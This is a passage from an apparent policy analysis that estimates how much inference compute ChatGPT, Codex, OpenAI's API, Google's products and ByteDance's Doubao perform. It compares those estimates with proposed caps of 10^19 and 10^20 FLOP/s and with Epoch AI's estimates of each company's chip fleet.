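The text the model reads also adds to the computation. Most questions are short, but Fry said that ChatGPT searches the web for questions about current facts, health or money, and the model then has to read the results. Chatterji and colleagues found that about two-thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or criticise text that the user supplies. If one message in ten made the model read 5,000 new tokens, the average would rise by another 500 tokens per message. An average of 2,000 tokens per message, including hidden reasoning and newly read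 text, is therefore possible, but it looks high because 73% of messages were unrelated to work and only 4.2% concerned programming.

ChatGPT's users also make 1.5 billion images a week, according to Kantrowitz, or about 2,500 a second. If each image took 4 × 10^14 FLOP, the same as 2,000 tokens of text, images would add a tenth to the chat total of 10^19 FLOP/s. OpenAI hasn't published the computation per image, so images could add much less than that or somewhat more.

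### Agents that work between messages

One message to an agent can start hours of work, in which the model reads files, runs programs and calls itself hundreds of times. Message counts are therefore a poor measure of how much computation agents use. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had more than 2 million weekly users in early 2026, far fewer than ChatGPT. But at 10^19 FLOP/s, ordinary chat amounts to only 4.4 trillion tokens a day. Two million Codex users would match that if they averaged 2.2 million new tokens a day each.

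A million new tokens a day is plausible for an agent. A coding agent's input is typically 25,000 tokens per request. If OpenAI has stored nine-tenths of that from earlier requests, each request involves about 2,500 new tokens of input and perhaps 1,000 of output, so an agent that makes 290 requests in a day processes a million new tokens. If users averaged that much, 2 million of them would add 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, nearly half as much as chat. The average is a guess, because many weekly users don't run Codex every day, but the number of users has probably grown since OpenAI published the 2 million figure.

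Some people use far more. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 of tokens a day. That would buy about 600 million tokens at the average market price ITPro quotes, 99 cents per million in September 2026. The true number is probably lower, since OpenAI's best models cost more than the average, and most of the tokens are presumably stored text that the model rereads. Even if only a tenth of the 600 million were new, a researcher would use 60 times as many as the Codex user in the example.

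Altman has described an even heavier user. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman, dezvăluire din interiorul OpenAI* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's top consumer uses about 100 billion tokens a month, and that he had found someone outside the company who used more. That is 39,000 tokens a second. If nine-tenths of them are stored, one person's agents perform about 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about as much as 90,000 ordinary chat users cause on average. About 130,000 people with this usage would bring performed compute to 10^20 FLOP/s.

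Always-on assistants could spread this kind of use to many more people. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that keep working when their owners aren't sending messages. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of the launch, reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can run several projects at once, and looks in the background for ways to help. OpenAI first offered Dots on its more expensive plans. *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (Sostav, 2026), a Russian report citing Bloomberg, says that OpenAI then extended them to the cheaper Plus plan and that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers.

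If each Dot processed a million new tokens a day, or about 12 a second, 43 million Dots would together perform 10^20 FLOP/s. ChatGPT has more than twice that many paying subscribers. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tokens a Dot processes, and the company has a strong incentive to limit the number. But the example shows how a mass-market service could reach the higher cap without gaining users.

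### The range, and the input that matters most

A central estimate for late 2026 is that ChatGPT and Codex together perform about 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, five times the figure for July 2025. This assumes 4.4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 1,000 tokens each, and 2 million Codex users at a million new tokens each per day. The total is 74 million tokens a second, at 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. It excludes Dots.

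| Step | Performed compute (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| July 2025: 2.5 billion messages a day, 500 tokens each | 2.9 × 10^18 |
| 1.2 billion users, each sending as many messages as before | 5.1 × 10^18 |
| Half of messages go to reasoning models, which triples their tokens | 1.0 × 10^19 |
| Codex: 2 million users, a million new tokens a day each | 1.5 × 10^19 |

The new users add 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s to the total, reasoning adds 5.1 × 10^18 and Codex adds 4.6 × 10^18. Most of the increase therefore comes from reasoning and Codex, the two steps on which OpenAI has published the least.

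The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Low value | Central value | High value | Total performed compute, low to high (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token | 3 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^11 | 10^12 | 2.2 × 10^18 to 7.4 × 10^19 |
| New tokens a day per Codex user | 100,000 | 1 million | 5 million | 1.1 × 10^19 to 3.3 × 10^19 |
| New tokens per chat message | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 9.7 × 10^18 to 2.5 × 10^19 |
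| Messages a day | 2.5 billion | 4.4 billion | 6.6 billion | 1.0 × 10^19 to 2.0 × 10^19 |

The computation per token contributes the most uncertainty to the total. It moves the total by a factor of 33, while no other input moves it by much more than a factor of three. OpenAI could remove most of the uncertainty by publishing the number of active parameters in each model and the share of traffic each handles. A new message count would narrow the range much less.

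The low end of that range is more plausible than the high end, because more than nine in ten of ChatGPT's users don't pay and small models may answer most of their questions. Agents raise the estimate, because people who run them for hours usually want the best model available, and Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. A plausible range for the total is 2 × 10^18 to 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Setting every input to its extreme gives a range of 5 × 10^17 to 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, but all four inputs are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction.

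The central estimate of 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s is 50% above 10^19 and 15% of 10^20. Rated capacity is higher, ranging from 3.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation to 1.5 × 10^20 at 10%. It exceeds 10^19 across this range and exceeds 10^20 when utilisation is below 15%.

### Developer traffic

Other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products through its application programming interface (API) and pay for each token. OpenAI (2025) reported that the API processes 6 billion tokens a minute. Altman announced the figure on 6 October 2025 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*) and compared it with 200 million a minute in 2023, a thirtyfold increase in about two years. Six billion tokens a minute is 8.6 trillion a day, or 10^8 a second. At the central estimate of 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, this takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is twice the lower cap and a fifth of the higher.

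OpenAI later reported a higher figure of more than 15 billion tokens a minute. It also mentioned 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, which dates the announcement to early 2026. Fifteen billion tokens a minute is 2.5 × 10^8 a second, which by the same calculation takes 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, five times the lower cap and half the higher one.

Those calculations treat every token as new, which probably overstates the computation. OpenAI says its API "processes" these tokens but doesn't say whether the count includes stored text. If OpenAI's traffic resembles the OpenRouter average of 6,000 tokens read and 800 written, and 70% of the input is stored, only 2,600 of each 6,800 tokens are new. The 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s would then fall to 1.9 × 10^19. Developers also send many simple tasks, such as sorting emails or tagging products, to small models. If the whole volume ran at the low value of 3 × 10^10 FLOP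 per token, it would take 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s even with no stored text.

Developer traffic probably still exceeds consumer chat. In early 2026 the API handled about 22 trillion tokens a day. Nine hundred million ChatGPT users, each sending 26 messages a week at 1,000 tokens per message, would account for 3.3 trillion a day. The API's raw count is more than six times as large, or about two and a half times as large after the deduction for stored text. An estimate of OpenAI's computation based only on ChatGPT's message count therefore leaves out more than half of the total.

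API traffic grew by a factor of 2.5 between October 2025 and early 2026. If it grew by the same factor again by October 2026, it would now be about 37 billion tokens a minute. Processing that traffic would take 1.25 × 10^20 FLOP/s with no stored text, which is above the higher cap, or 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s with the deduction for stored text. This estimate extrapolates from two points, and customers who complain about cost may already have slowed the growth.

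Adding the API's 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s to the 1.5 × 10^19 for ChatGPT and Codex gives a total of 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is more than three times the lower cap and about a third of the higher one. The total may count some Codex work twice, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the API figure includes Codex. It also combines a user count from September with API traffic from early in the year, so it is too low if API use kept growing.

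### Peak hours

All these rates are averages over a day or longer, but a cap that applies at every moment should be compared with the busiest hour. If all of ChatGPT's users lived in one time zone and spread their messages evenly over 16 waking hours, the rate during those hours would be 1.5 times the daily average. Users are actually spread across time zones, which lowers the peak; the United States accounts for only 330 million of 2.5 billion messages, or 13%. But people also use ChatGPT more at certain hours, which raises the peak. OpenAI hasn't published its hourly traffic, and 1.5 is a reasonable guess for the ratio of peak to average. It would put the combined peak at about 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, five times the lower cap and half of the higher.

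## What do Google's and ByteDance's published token counts imply?

The ChatGPT estimates rest on guesses about how many tokens a message takes. Google publishes token totals, so an estimate for its products needs no message count. At the company's developer conference in May 2026, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, said that Google was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion (3.2 × 10^15) tokens a month. An average month has 2.63 million seconds, so the calculation is:

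3.2 × 10^15 tokens ÷ 2.63 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^9 tokens per second

1.2 × 10^9 tokens per second × 2 × 10^11 FLOP ≈ 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s

That is 24 times 10^19 FLOP/s and 2.4 times 10^20.

Pichai also gave the totals for May 2024 and May 2025. Google (2025) announced 980 trillion tokens with its results in July 2025, and Pichai (2025) reported more than 1.3 quadrillion that October. The table's last column shows how many active parameters the average token could use before total computation reached 10^20 FLOP/s.

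| Announced | Tokens a month | Tokens a second | FLOP/s at 2 × 10^11 per token | Active parameters at which the total is 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | 3.7 million | 7.4 × 10^17 | 13.5 trillion |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | 180 million | 3.7 × 10^19 | 270 billion |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | 370 million | 7.5 × 10^19 | 130 billion |
| October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion | 490 million | 9.9 × 10^19 | 100 billion |
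| May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | 1.2 billion | 2.4 × 10^20 | 41 billion |

Google seems not to have updated the monthly total since May 2026, but every quarter it reports how fast developers and companies use its models through its APIs. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives that rate as 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly 32 billion a year later. Processing 32 billion tokens a minute takes 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s at the central value per token, so Google's API traffic alone could exceed the higher cap. Applying the same deduction for stored text as for OpenAI's API lowers this to 4.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

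### What the total includes

Pichai describes the monthly total as tokens processed "across our surfaces", meaning Google's products. These include the Gemini chatbot app, AI-written summaries in Search, the Workspace office programs, the Chrome browser and software that cloud customers build on Google's models. Google doesn't break the total down by product, but the API rate allows a partial split.

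In October 2025 customers' direct API use was about 310 trillion tokens a month, or 24% of the total. In May 2026 it was 19 billion tokens a minute, or 830 trillion a month, which was 26% of the total. If the APIs still accounted for 26% in October 2026, the total was about 5.4 quadrillion tokens a month. That would take 4.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s at the central value. The computation would stay within 10^20 FLOP/s only if the average token used no more than 24 billion active parameters.

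Google's total may also include tokens used by its own programmers. Pichai said that the company's internal developer tools processed more than 3 trillion tokens a day in May, up from half a trillion in March. That is about 90 trillion a month, or 3% of the total if Google includes it. Pichai said the volume was doubling every few weeks, and three more doublings would have brought it close to what API customers used in May.

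The remaining 2.3 quadrillion tokens a month, about 71%, must come mostly from Search, the Gemini app and Google's other products. Search could easily be a large part of that. Google handles 13.7 billion searches a day, so if Search accounted for all the remaining tokens, it would use about 5,500 per search. A model has to read several web pages to write a summary, so a search that produces one could use that many tokens or more.

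According to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, Google's monthly token total mostly measures computing effort and is a poor guide to how much people use its products. The article cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. Part of the growth in Google's total therefore comes from models that use more tokens per request.

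This is a fair objection to the figure as a sign of popularity, but it matters less for a compute cap, which limits computation whether or not anyone benefits from it. The bigger problem here is that Google adds up tokens from models of very different sizes, so a token from its smallest model counts as much as one from its largest.

### Above or below 41 billion active parameters

At Google's token rate in May 2026, performed compute reaches 10^20 FLOP/s when the average number of active parameters, with each model weighted by the tokens it processes, is 41 billion:

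10^20 FLOP/s ÷ (2 × 1.22 × 10^9 tokens per second) ≈ 41 × 10^9 active parameters

If all of Google's tokens went through a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, the total would be 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It would be 7.8 × 10^19 with Kimi K2.6 (32 billion) and 1.2 × 10^20 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro (49 billion). Google is almost certainly above the lower cap of 10^19 FLOP/s, because staying under it would require an average below 4.1 billion active parameters, less than a third of V4-Flash's.

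Google doesn't publish the number of active parameters in its main Gemini models, but it clearly sends much of its traffic to small ones. According to Rijo, free Gemini accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, the smallest model in the app, since 9 October 2026. The summaries in Search are free and reach more than 2.5 billion people a month, so Google has a strong reason to produce them cheaply. In July, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) called the Flash series Google's "workhorse" and said the company had cut the cost of answers in AI Mode, its chat-style search, to the lowest since launch.

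If 70% of the tokens go to models with 15 billion active parameters and 30% to models with 100 billion, the low and central values used for ChatGPT, the average is 40.5 billion, almost exactly the break-even. Traffic on OpenRouter gives some idea of whether 70% is realistic. In the last week of November 2026, models with "Flash" in their names handled about 152 trillion of the 252 trillion tokens on the service, according to 經濟通's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高*, a Hong Kong news report. That is 60% of all tokens, or 85% of those handled by the nine models in the published ranking. A 60% share would give an average of 49 billion, and an 85% share 28 billion. OpenRouter's customers are developers, most of whom were using Chinese models that week, so the comparison with Google is loose.

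A model labeled "Flash" also isn't necessarily small. Pichai said in May that Gemini 3.5 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro on almost all benchmarks and cost less than half as much as comparable frontier models. GPT-5.5's price suggests that it has about 120 billion active parameters. If Pichai was comparing 3.5 Flash with models like GPT-5.5, and if price is proportional to size, 3.5 Flash could have as many as 60 billion active parameters, well above the break-even.

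Stored prompts raise the break-even if Google's total includes them, but Pichai doesn't say whether it does. If it does, and if API customers and Google's programmers store as much as in the OpenRouter example, only 2,600 of every 6,800 tokens they use are new. The estimate of Google's new tokens then falls from 3.2 to 2.6 quadrillion a month, and the break-even rises to 50 billion active parameters. It would rise to 107 billion if all of Google's traffic followed the same pattern, but this is unlikely because each search brings up different pages to read.

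Counting attention, which the two-operation rule leaves out, would lower the break-even. If attention added 50% to the computation, the break-even would fall to 27 billion. Attention adds more than that for Kimi K2.6 after an 8,000-token prompt.

Images probably make little difference. By May 2026 people had made more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana models. If that took nine months, they made about 2,100 images a second. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per image, the figure guessed for ChatGPT's images, this would use less than 1% of 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Google also handles more than 50 billion visual searches a month, according to the Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. At 1,000 tokens each, these searches would account for less than 2% of the May token total.

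Video could add more computation. People made about 160 million videos with Google's Veo 3 model between late July and late October 2025, or 19 a second. Each video would have to take about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to add 10^19 FLOP/s in total, which is roughly nine minutes on an H100 at full 16-bit speed. Google hasn't published how much computation a video takes. It is unclear whether the token total includes image and video generation, though The Decoder thinks it probably does.

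Google's performed compute in May 2026 was probably close to 10^20 FLOP/s, and slightly more likely below that than above. The 70/30 mix gives 9.9 × 10^19, and the smaller deduction for stored text lowers that to 8.1 × 10^19, before any addition for attention. The plausible range runs from 4 × 10^19, if nearly every token goes to a small model, to 2.5 × 10^20, if the average model is as large as Kimi K3. By October, a figure above 10^20 looked more likely than one below. If the total grew as fast as API traffic, the estimate of 8.1 × 10^19 rises to 1.4 × 10^20.

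### How much of it is the chatbot

These totals cover everything Google does with its models, and the Gemini app is probably a small part of that. The app had more than 900 million monthly users in May 2026 and passed a billion by October, but Google doesn't publish how many messages they send. Rijo cites an estimate by the research firm Comscore that Gemini received 30% of American prompts to seven AI assistants in June 2026, compared with 50% for ChatGPT. If the same ratio holds worldwide and ChatGPT receives 4.4 billion messages a day, Gemini receives about 2.6 billion.

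At 1,000 tokens per message, 2.6 billion messages a day come to 80 trillion tokens a month, or 2.5% of Google's total in May. Processing them would take 6.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s at the central value for FLOP per token, and 9 × 10^17 on a small model. Even at 5,000 tokens per message, the app would account for only an eighth of Google's total. The message estimate is probably too high, because it gives every monthly user 2.6 messages a day, and many of them open the app only occasionally. Comscore also didn't disclose the size of its panels.

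Google's own energy figure provides another check. The Decoder reports Google's claim that a typical text prompt in the Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours, close to Epoch's 0.3 for a GPT-4o reply of 10^14 FLOP. If Google's chips use about the same energy per operation, a typical prompt takes 8 × 10^13 FLOP, and 2.6 billion prompts a day take 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The Decoder notes that the figure leaves out long documents, image generation and agents, so the average request must take more. A reasonable estimate for the app is 1 to 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is below both caps.

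The result depends on which Google products count as its chatbot. AI Mode answers questions in a conversation much as the Gemini app does, and it has more than a billion monthly users. On the October earnings call, Pichai said Google was building "one seamless experience" out of AI Mode, its search summaries and traditional Search, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). A regulator measuring the computation Google's chatbot uses would then have to decide how much of Search to include, and Search probably takes far more computation than the app.

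### ByteDance's Doubao

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses the name Doubao for both a chatbot and the family of models that runs it. Its published token count covers the models. On 23 June 2026 Tan Dai, president of its cloud business, Volcano Engine, said the models were processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day (李, 2026, *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*). Two years earlier the figure was 120 billion.

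ByteDance's 180 trillion tokens a day is 5.5 quadrillion a month, 1.7 times Google's total from the month before. That is 2.1 billion tokens a second, which takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s at the central value for FLOP per token. The break-even model size is 24 billion active parameters. The table shows how much computation each company would use if all its tokens went through a model of a given size.

| Model size | Active parameters | Google, May 2026 (FLOP/s) | Doubao, June 2026 (FLOP/s) |
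|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 3.2 × 10^19 | 5.4 × 10^19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 32 billion | 7.8 × 10^19 | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.0 × 10^20 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 2.5 × 10^20 | 4.3 × 10^20 |

The chatbot again accounts for little of the total. 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that more than 200 million people use the Doubao app each day. If each of them sent ten messages of 1,000 tokens, the app would use 2 trillion tokens a day, just over 1% of the total. Each user would need about 900,000 tokens a day for the app to account for all 180 trillion.

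Outside companies don't seem to explain the rest. 世界新聞網's *AI推理需求爆發 中企搶建Token工廠 火山引擎市占奪冠* cites the research firm IDC's estimate that customers of China's public clouds used 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025, and gives Volcano Engine 49.5% of the market, so its customers used 2.6 trillion a day. Doubao's count grew more than tenfold in the year to June 2026, so it was at most 18 trillion a day in the middle of 2025, and outside customers accounted for roughly 15% of it. Most of the remainder presumably came from ByteDance's own products, whose use the company doesn't itemise.

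ByteDance has a strong reason to use small models, since the Doubao app earned less than a million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, or under 0.005 yuan per user. The total would also be lower if the token count includes stored text. At the OpenRouter proportions, the break-even would be 63 billion active parameters. Doubao's performed compute is about as likely to be above 10^20 FLOP/s as below it, and almost certainly above 10^19.

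When Tan launched Doubao 2.1 Pro, he showed more than 500 agents working together to build a virtual city. Even if each agent processed 100 new tokens a second, together they would need only 10^16 FLOP/s at the central estimate of model size, a ten-thousandth of the higher cap. Aguirre worries about this kind of coordination between copies, but almost all the computation in Doubao's total must come from other work.

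Larger models could quickly raise the total. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance is training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, though Reuters could not verify the report (*ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports*, Reuters story in The Standard, 2026). If the model's ratio of total to active parameters matched Kimi K3's, it would use about 370 billion parameters per token, and serving about 6.5% of Doubao's June traffic would take 10^20 FLOP/s.

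## How large are the chip fleets that serve these products?

The estimates for ChatGPT, Google and Doubao all multiply messages or tokens by a guess at the computation per token. Chip counts provide a check without that guess, because a company cannot perform more operations per second than its chips allow. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the chips available to five large American developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the most, with a rated capacity about 17 times the higher cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. OpenAI's published usage accounts for only a few per cent of the capacity that serves its customers.

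### How Epoch counts chips

Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) relies on indirect evidence such as electricity use, spending and satellite-based studies of data centres. The estimates cover the chips a company can use, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. Google owns its chips but rents many to other firms, and Epoch excludes those from its total for Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab.

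Epoch calculates H100-equivalents from each chip's peak 8-bit rate, without sparsity. An Nvidia GB200 Blackwell chip counts as 2.53 H100s, and a Google TPUv7 as about 2.3.

OpenAI provides the best evidence. Parekh, in *OpenAI shows Growth Scaling with AI Compute*, quotes the company's statement that its computing capacity drew 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts gigawatts into chips. An H100 and its share of the server and network equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million H100s. It could instead run about 900,000 GB200s, which are equivalent to 2.3 million H100s. OpenAI had a mixture of chips, and Epoch assumes that each year's additions matched what Nvidia had sold a few months earlier. That gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents for 2025.

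The largest uncertainty is what "1.9 gigawatts" covers. Epoch gives a 90% probability that it covers only computing equipment. If it also includes cooling and other building systems, the fleet estimate falls to just over a million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, close to the estimate from power. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 and 384,000.

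Both methods probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these chips might add about 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%.

The evidence for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, is weaker. The main input is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of the power the memo gives OpenAI, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or that its chips, about half of which are Amazon's Trainium2, cost less. One Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, presumably all or mostly for Anthropic, which supports a large total.

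Epoch starts from the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and assumes 69% were running. Google's finance chief said about half of the company's machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which gives DeepMind 46% of the running total, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents. That figure includes the chips used to answer questions in the Gemini app and write summaries in Search.

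Meta's total depends on a similar guess. The company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents running, and Epoch assigns roughly half of them to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range of 33% to 80%. Meta uses most of the rest to select posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The estimate for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has published details of the two data centres near Memphis that hold most of its chips.

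| Developer | Chips available, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Rated capacity at 16 bits (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 × 10^21 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 9.9 × 10^20 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 6.1 × 10^20 |

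The chip counts come from Epoch AI's launch post. Epoch's documentation has a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000. Epoch calculates the intervals by drawing many random combinations of the uncertain inputs and dropping the lowest and highest 5% of the results. The intervals are therefore only as reliable as Epoch's judgement about each input, and some of those judgements, such as DeepMind's share of Google's chips, are based on very little data.

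### The caps as numbers of chips

At 16-bit precision, 10^20 FLOP/s is the rated capacity of about 101,000 H100s or 40,000 Blackwell chips. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 had 17 times that capacity, and the smallest fleet in the table had six times that capacity. The lower cap of 10^19 FLOP/s corresponds to about 10,000 H100s, or 0.6% of OpenAI's fleet.

Some single sites also exceed the higher cap. At 16 bits, Amazon's Indiana campus has a rated capacity of about 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and SpaceX's Colossus 1, with about 276,000 H100-equivalents, has 2.7 × 10^20. Based on Epoch AI's power figures, enough H100s to reach the higher cap would draw about 147 megawatts, and enough GB200s would draw about 84, compared with OpenAI's 1,900 megawatts.

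These multiples depend on numerical precision. At 8 bits, the rated capacity of every fleet in the table doubles. Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 60% of OpenAI's capacity in Epoch's estimate, double their rating again at 4 bits. If each of OpenAI's chips ran at its shortest number format, the fleet's rated capacity would be about 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 56 times the higher cap.

### How much of a fleet serves users

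Developers also use their chips to train models and run experiments. Epoch AI says that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and research and development. This split is based on spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing, of which about $8 billion went to research and training. Half of the fleet is about 870,000 H100-equivalents, which have a rated capacity of 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Epoch's interval for the whole fleet gives a range of 6.2 × 10^20 to 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s for that half.

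Other reports put the share slightly lower. The technology news site TechSpot reports that OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 was $7.5 billion, or 46% of the cloud bill. Cost of revenue is largely the cost of running models for customers. The reporters Babu and Rooprai cite a report in the technology publication The Information that inference costs rose fourfold in 2025. Epoch AI had put them at $1.8 billion for 2024, so a fourfold rise gives $7.2 billion, or 44%. All these figures probably come from the same company accounts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

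The 2024 baseline is also disputed. Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* reports spending of $546.8 million in the first quarter of 2024 and $748.3 million in the second, about $1.3 billion in total. To end the year at $1.8 billion, OpenAI would have had to spend less than half as much on inference in the second half of the year as in the first, while its user numbers were rising. The two sources may be counting different things, but if the higher figures are right, inference used a larger share of the fleet than Epoch assumed.

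Dividing chips in the same proportion as spending also assumes that each unit of capacity costs the same for research and inference. Research teams may get more of the newest chips, which cost less per operation, though no source establishes whether they do. Inference would then have less than half of the capacity.

Anthropic is the only other company in the table with a published figure. It disclosed its compute spending when it filed to go public in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), serving customers accounted for at most 44% of that spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Free use of Claude accounted for up to another 5% and 7%, respectively. If the combined share at the end of 2025 was between 34% and 49%, at most 400,000 to 580,000 of Anthropic's H100-equivalents were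 serving outside users, with a rated capacity of 4.0 to 5.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits.

The shares for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI are unknown. Epoch thinks xAI probably spent less on inference than on research in 2024, but gives no estimate for 2025.

### Usage fills a small part of the capacity

Serving ChatGPT's users took about 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s of performed compute in July 2025, and serving OpenAI's developer traffic took about 2 × 10^19 that October. This published usage totals 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 2.7% of the 8.6 × 10^20 that the inference half of OpenAI's fleet could perform running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic (2.1% to 3.7% across Epoch's interval).

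Some of this gap comes from comparing different dates. OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled during 2025, so it was much smaller in October than at the end of December. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, written in the autumn of 2025, estimated the fleet at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 800,000 to 1.4 million. It assigned 44%, or about 480,000, to inference. The inference chips could perform 4.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and usage in October was 5% of that. Using this estimate reduces the gap from a factor of 37 to 20.

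Low utilisation could explain most of what remains. At 10% utilisation, usage of 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s requires about 235,000 H100s, roughly half of the 480,000. The other half could be processing tokens that the simple estimate leaves out. The table includes these tokens for October 2025, using the same assumptions as the ChatGPT estimates and a model with 100 billion active parameters.

| Work in October 2025 | Performed compute (FLOP/s) | H100s needed at 10% utilisation |
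|---|---|---|
| Chat: 800 million weekly users, 3 billion messages a day, 500 tokens each | 3.4 × 10^18 | 35,000 |
| Developer traffic: 6 billion tokens a minute | 2.0 × 10^19 | 202,000 |
| Hidden reasoning: half of chat messages use three times the tokens | 3.4 × 10^18 | 35,000 |
| Web pages and documents: 500 more tokens per chat message | 3.4 × 10^18 | 35,000 |
| Attention over long prompts: 50% more for developer traffic | 1.0 × 10^19 | 101,000 |
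| Images: a tenth of chat, including reasoning | 7 × 10^17 | 7,000 |
| Total | 4.1 × 10^19 | 415,000 |

Long prompts are the largest addition, because developers send far more text than chat users do. The 50% for attention is the same round number used in the Google estimates. Reasoning adds little to this total because chat accounted for only about a seventh of the computation to begin with.

OpenAI also needs enough chips for its busiest hour. If traffic then runs at 1.5 times the daily average, the 480,000 chips would have to perform 6.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 13% of their 16-bit rating. This is within the range of 10 to 40% that other evidence supports, so a large hidden workload isn't needed to explain the size of the fleet. Chips held for the peak are not necessarily wasted at quiet times, because a company can give them to its researchers. Anthropic, for example, treats its computing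 capacity as one pool for all kinds of work, according to Tom's Hardware.

The table omits video because the number of videos OpenAI's users make is unknown. Google's users made about 19 videos a second with Veo 3 in the autumn of 2025. If OpenAI's users had made as many, and each video had kept an H100 busy for ten minutes, the videos would have needed about 11,400 chips, or 2% of the inference fleet. Video would take up a significant share of the fleet only if users made many more videos or each one needed much more computation.

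The gap would widen again if OpenAI's count of 6 billion developer tokens a minute includes stored text in the same proportion as in the OpenRouter example. Only 38% of those tokens would then be new, the table's total would fall to about 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and the chips would be running at only 7% of their 16-bit rating in the busiest hour. That is lower than the other evidence suggests, and it would leave capacity for work that no published figure covers, such as messages on ChatGPT's business plans.

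### An estimate that starts from the chips

Epoch AI also estimated computation from the chip fleet, assuming that the 480,000 H100-equivalents ran at 5 to 30% of their rated speed, with 4-bit precision where the chip supported it and 8-bit precision elsewhere. The result was about 10^25 FLOP a day, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is nearly three times the total in the table and above the higher cap.

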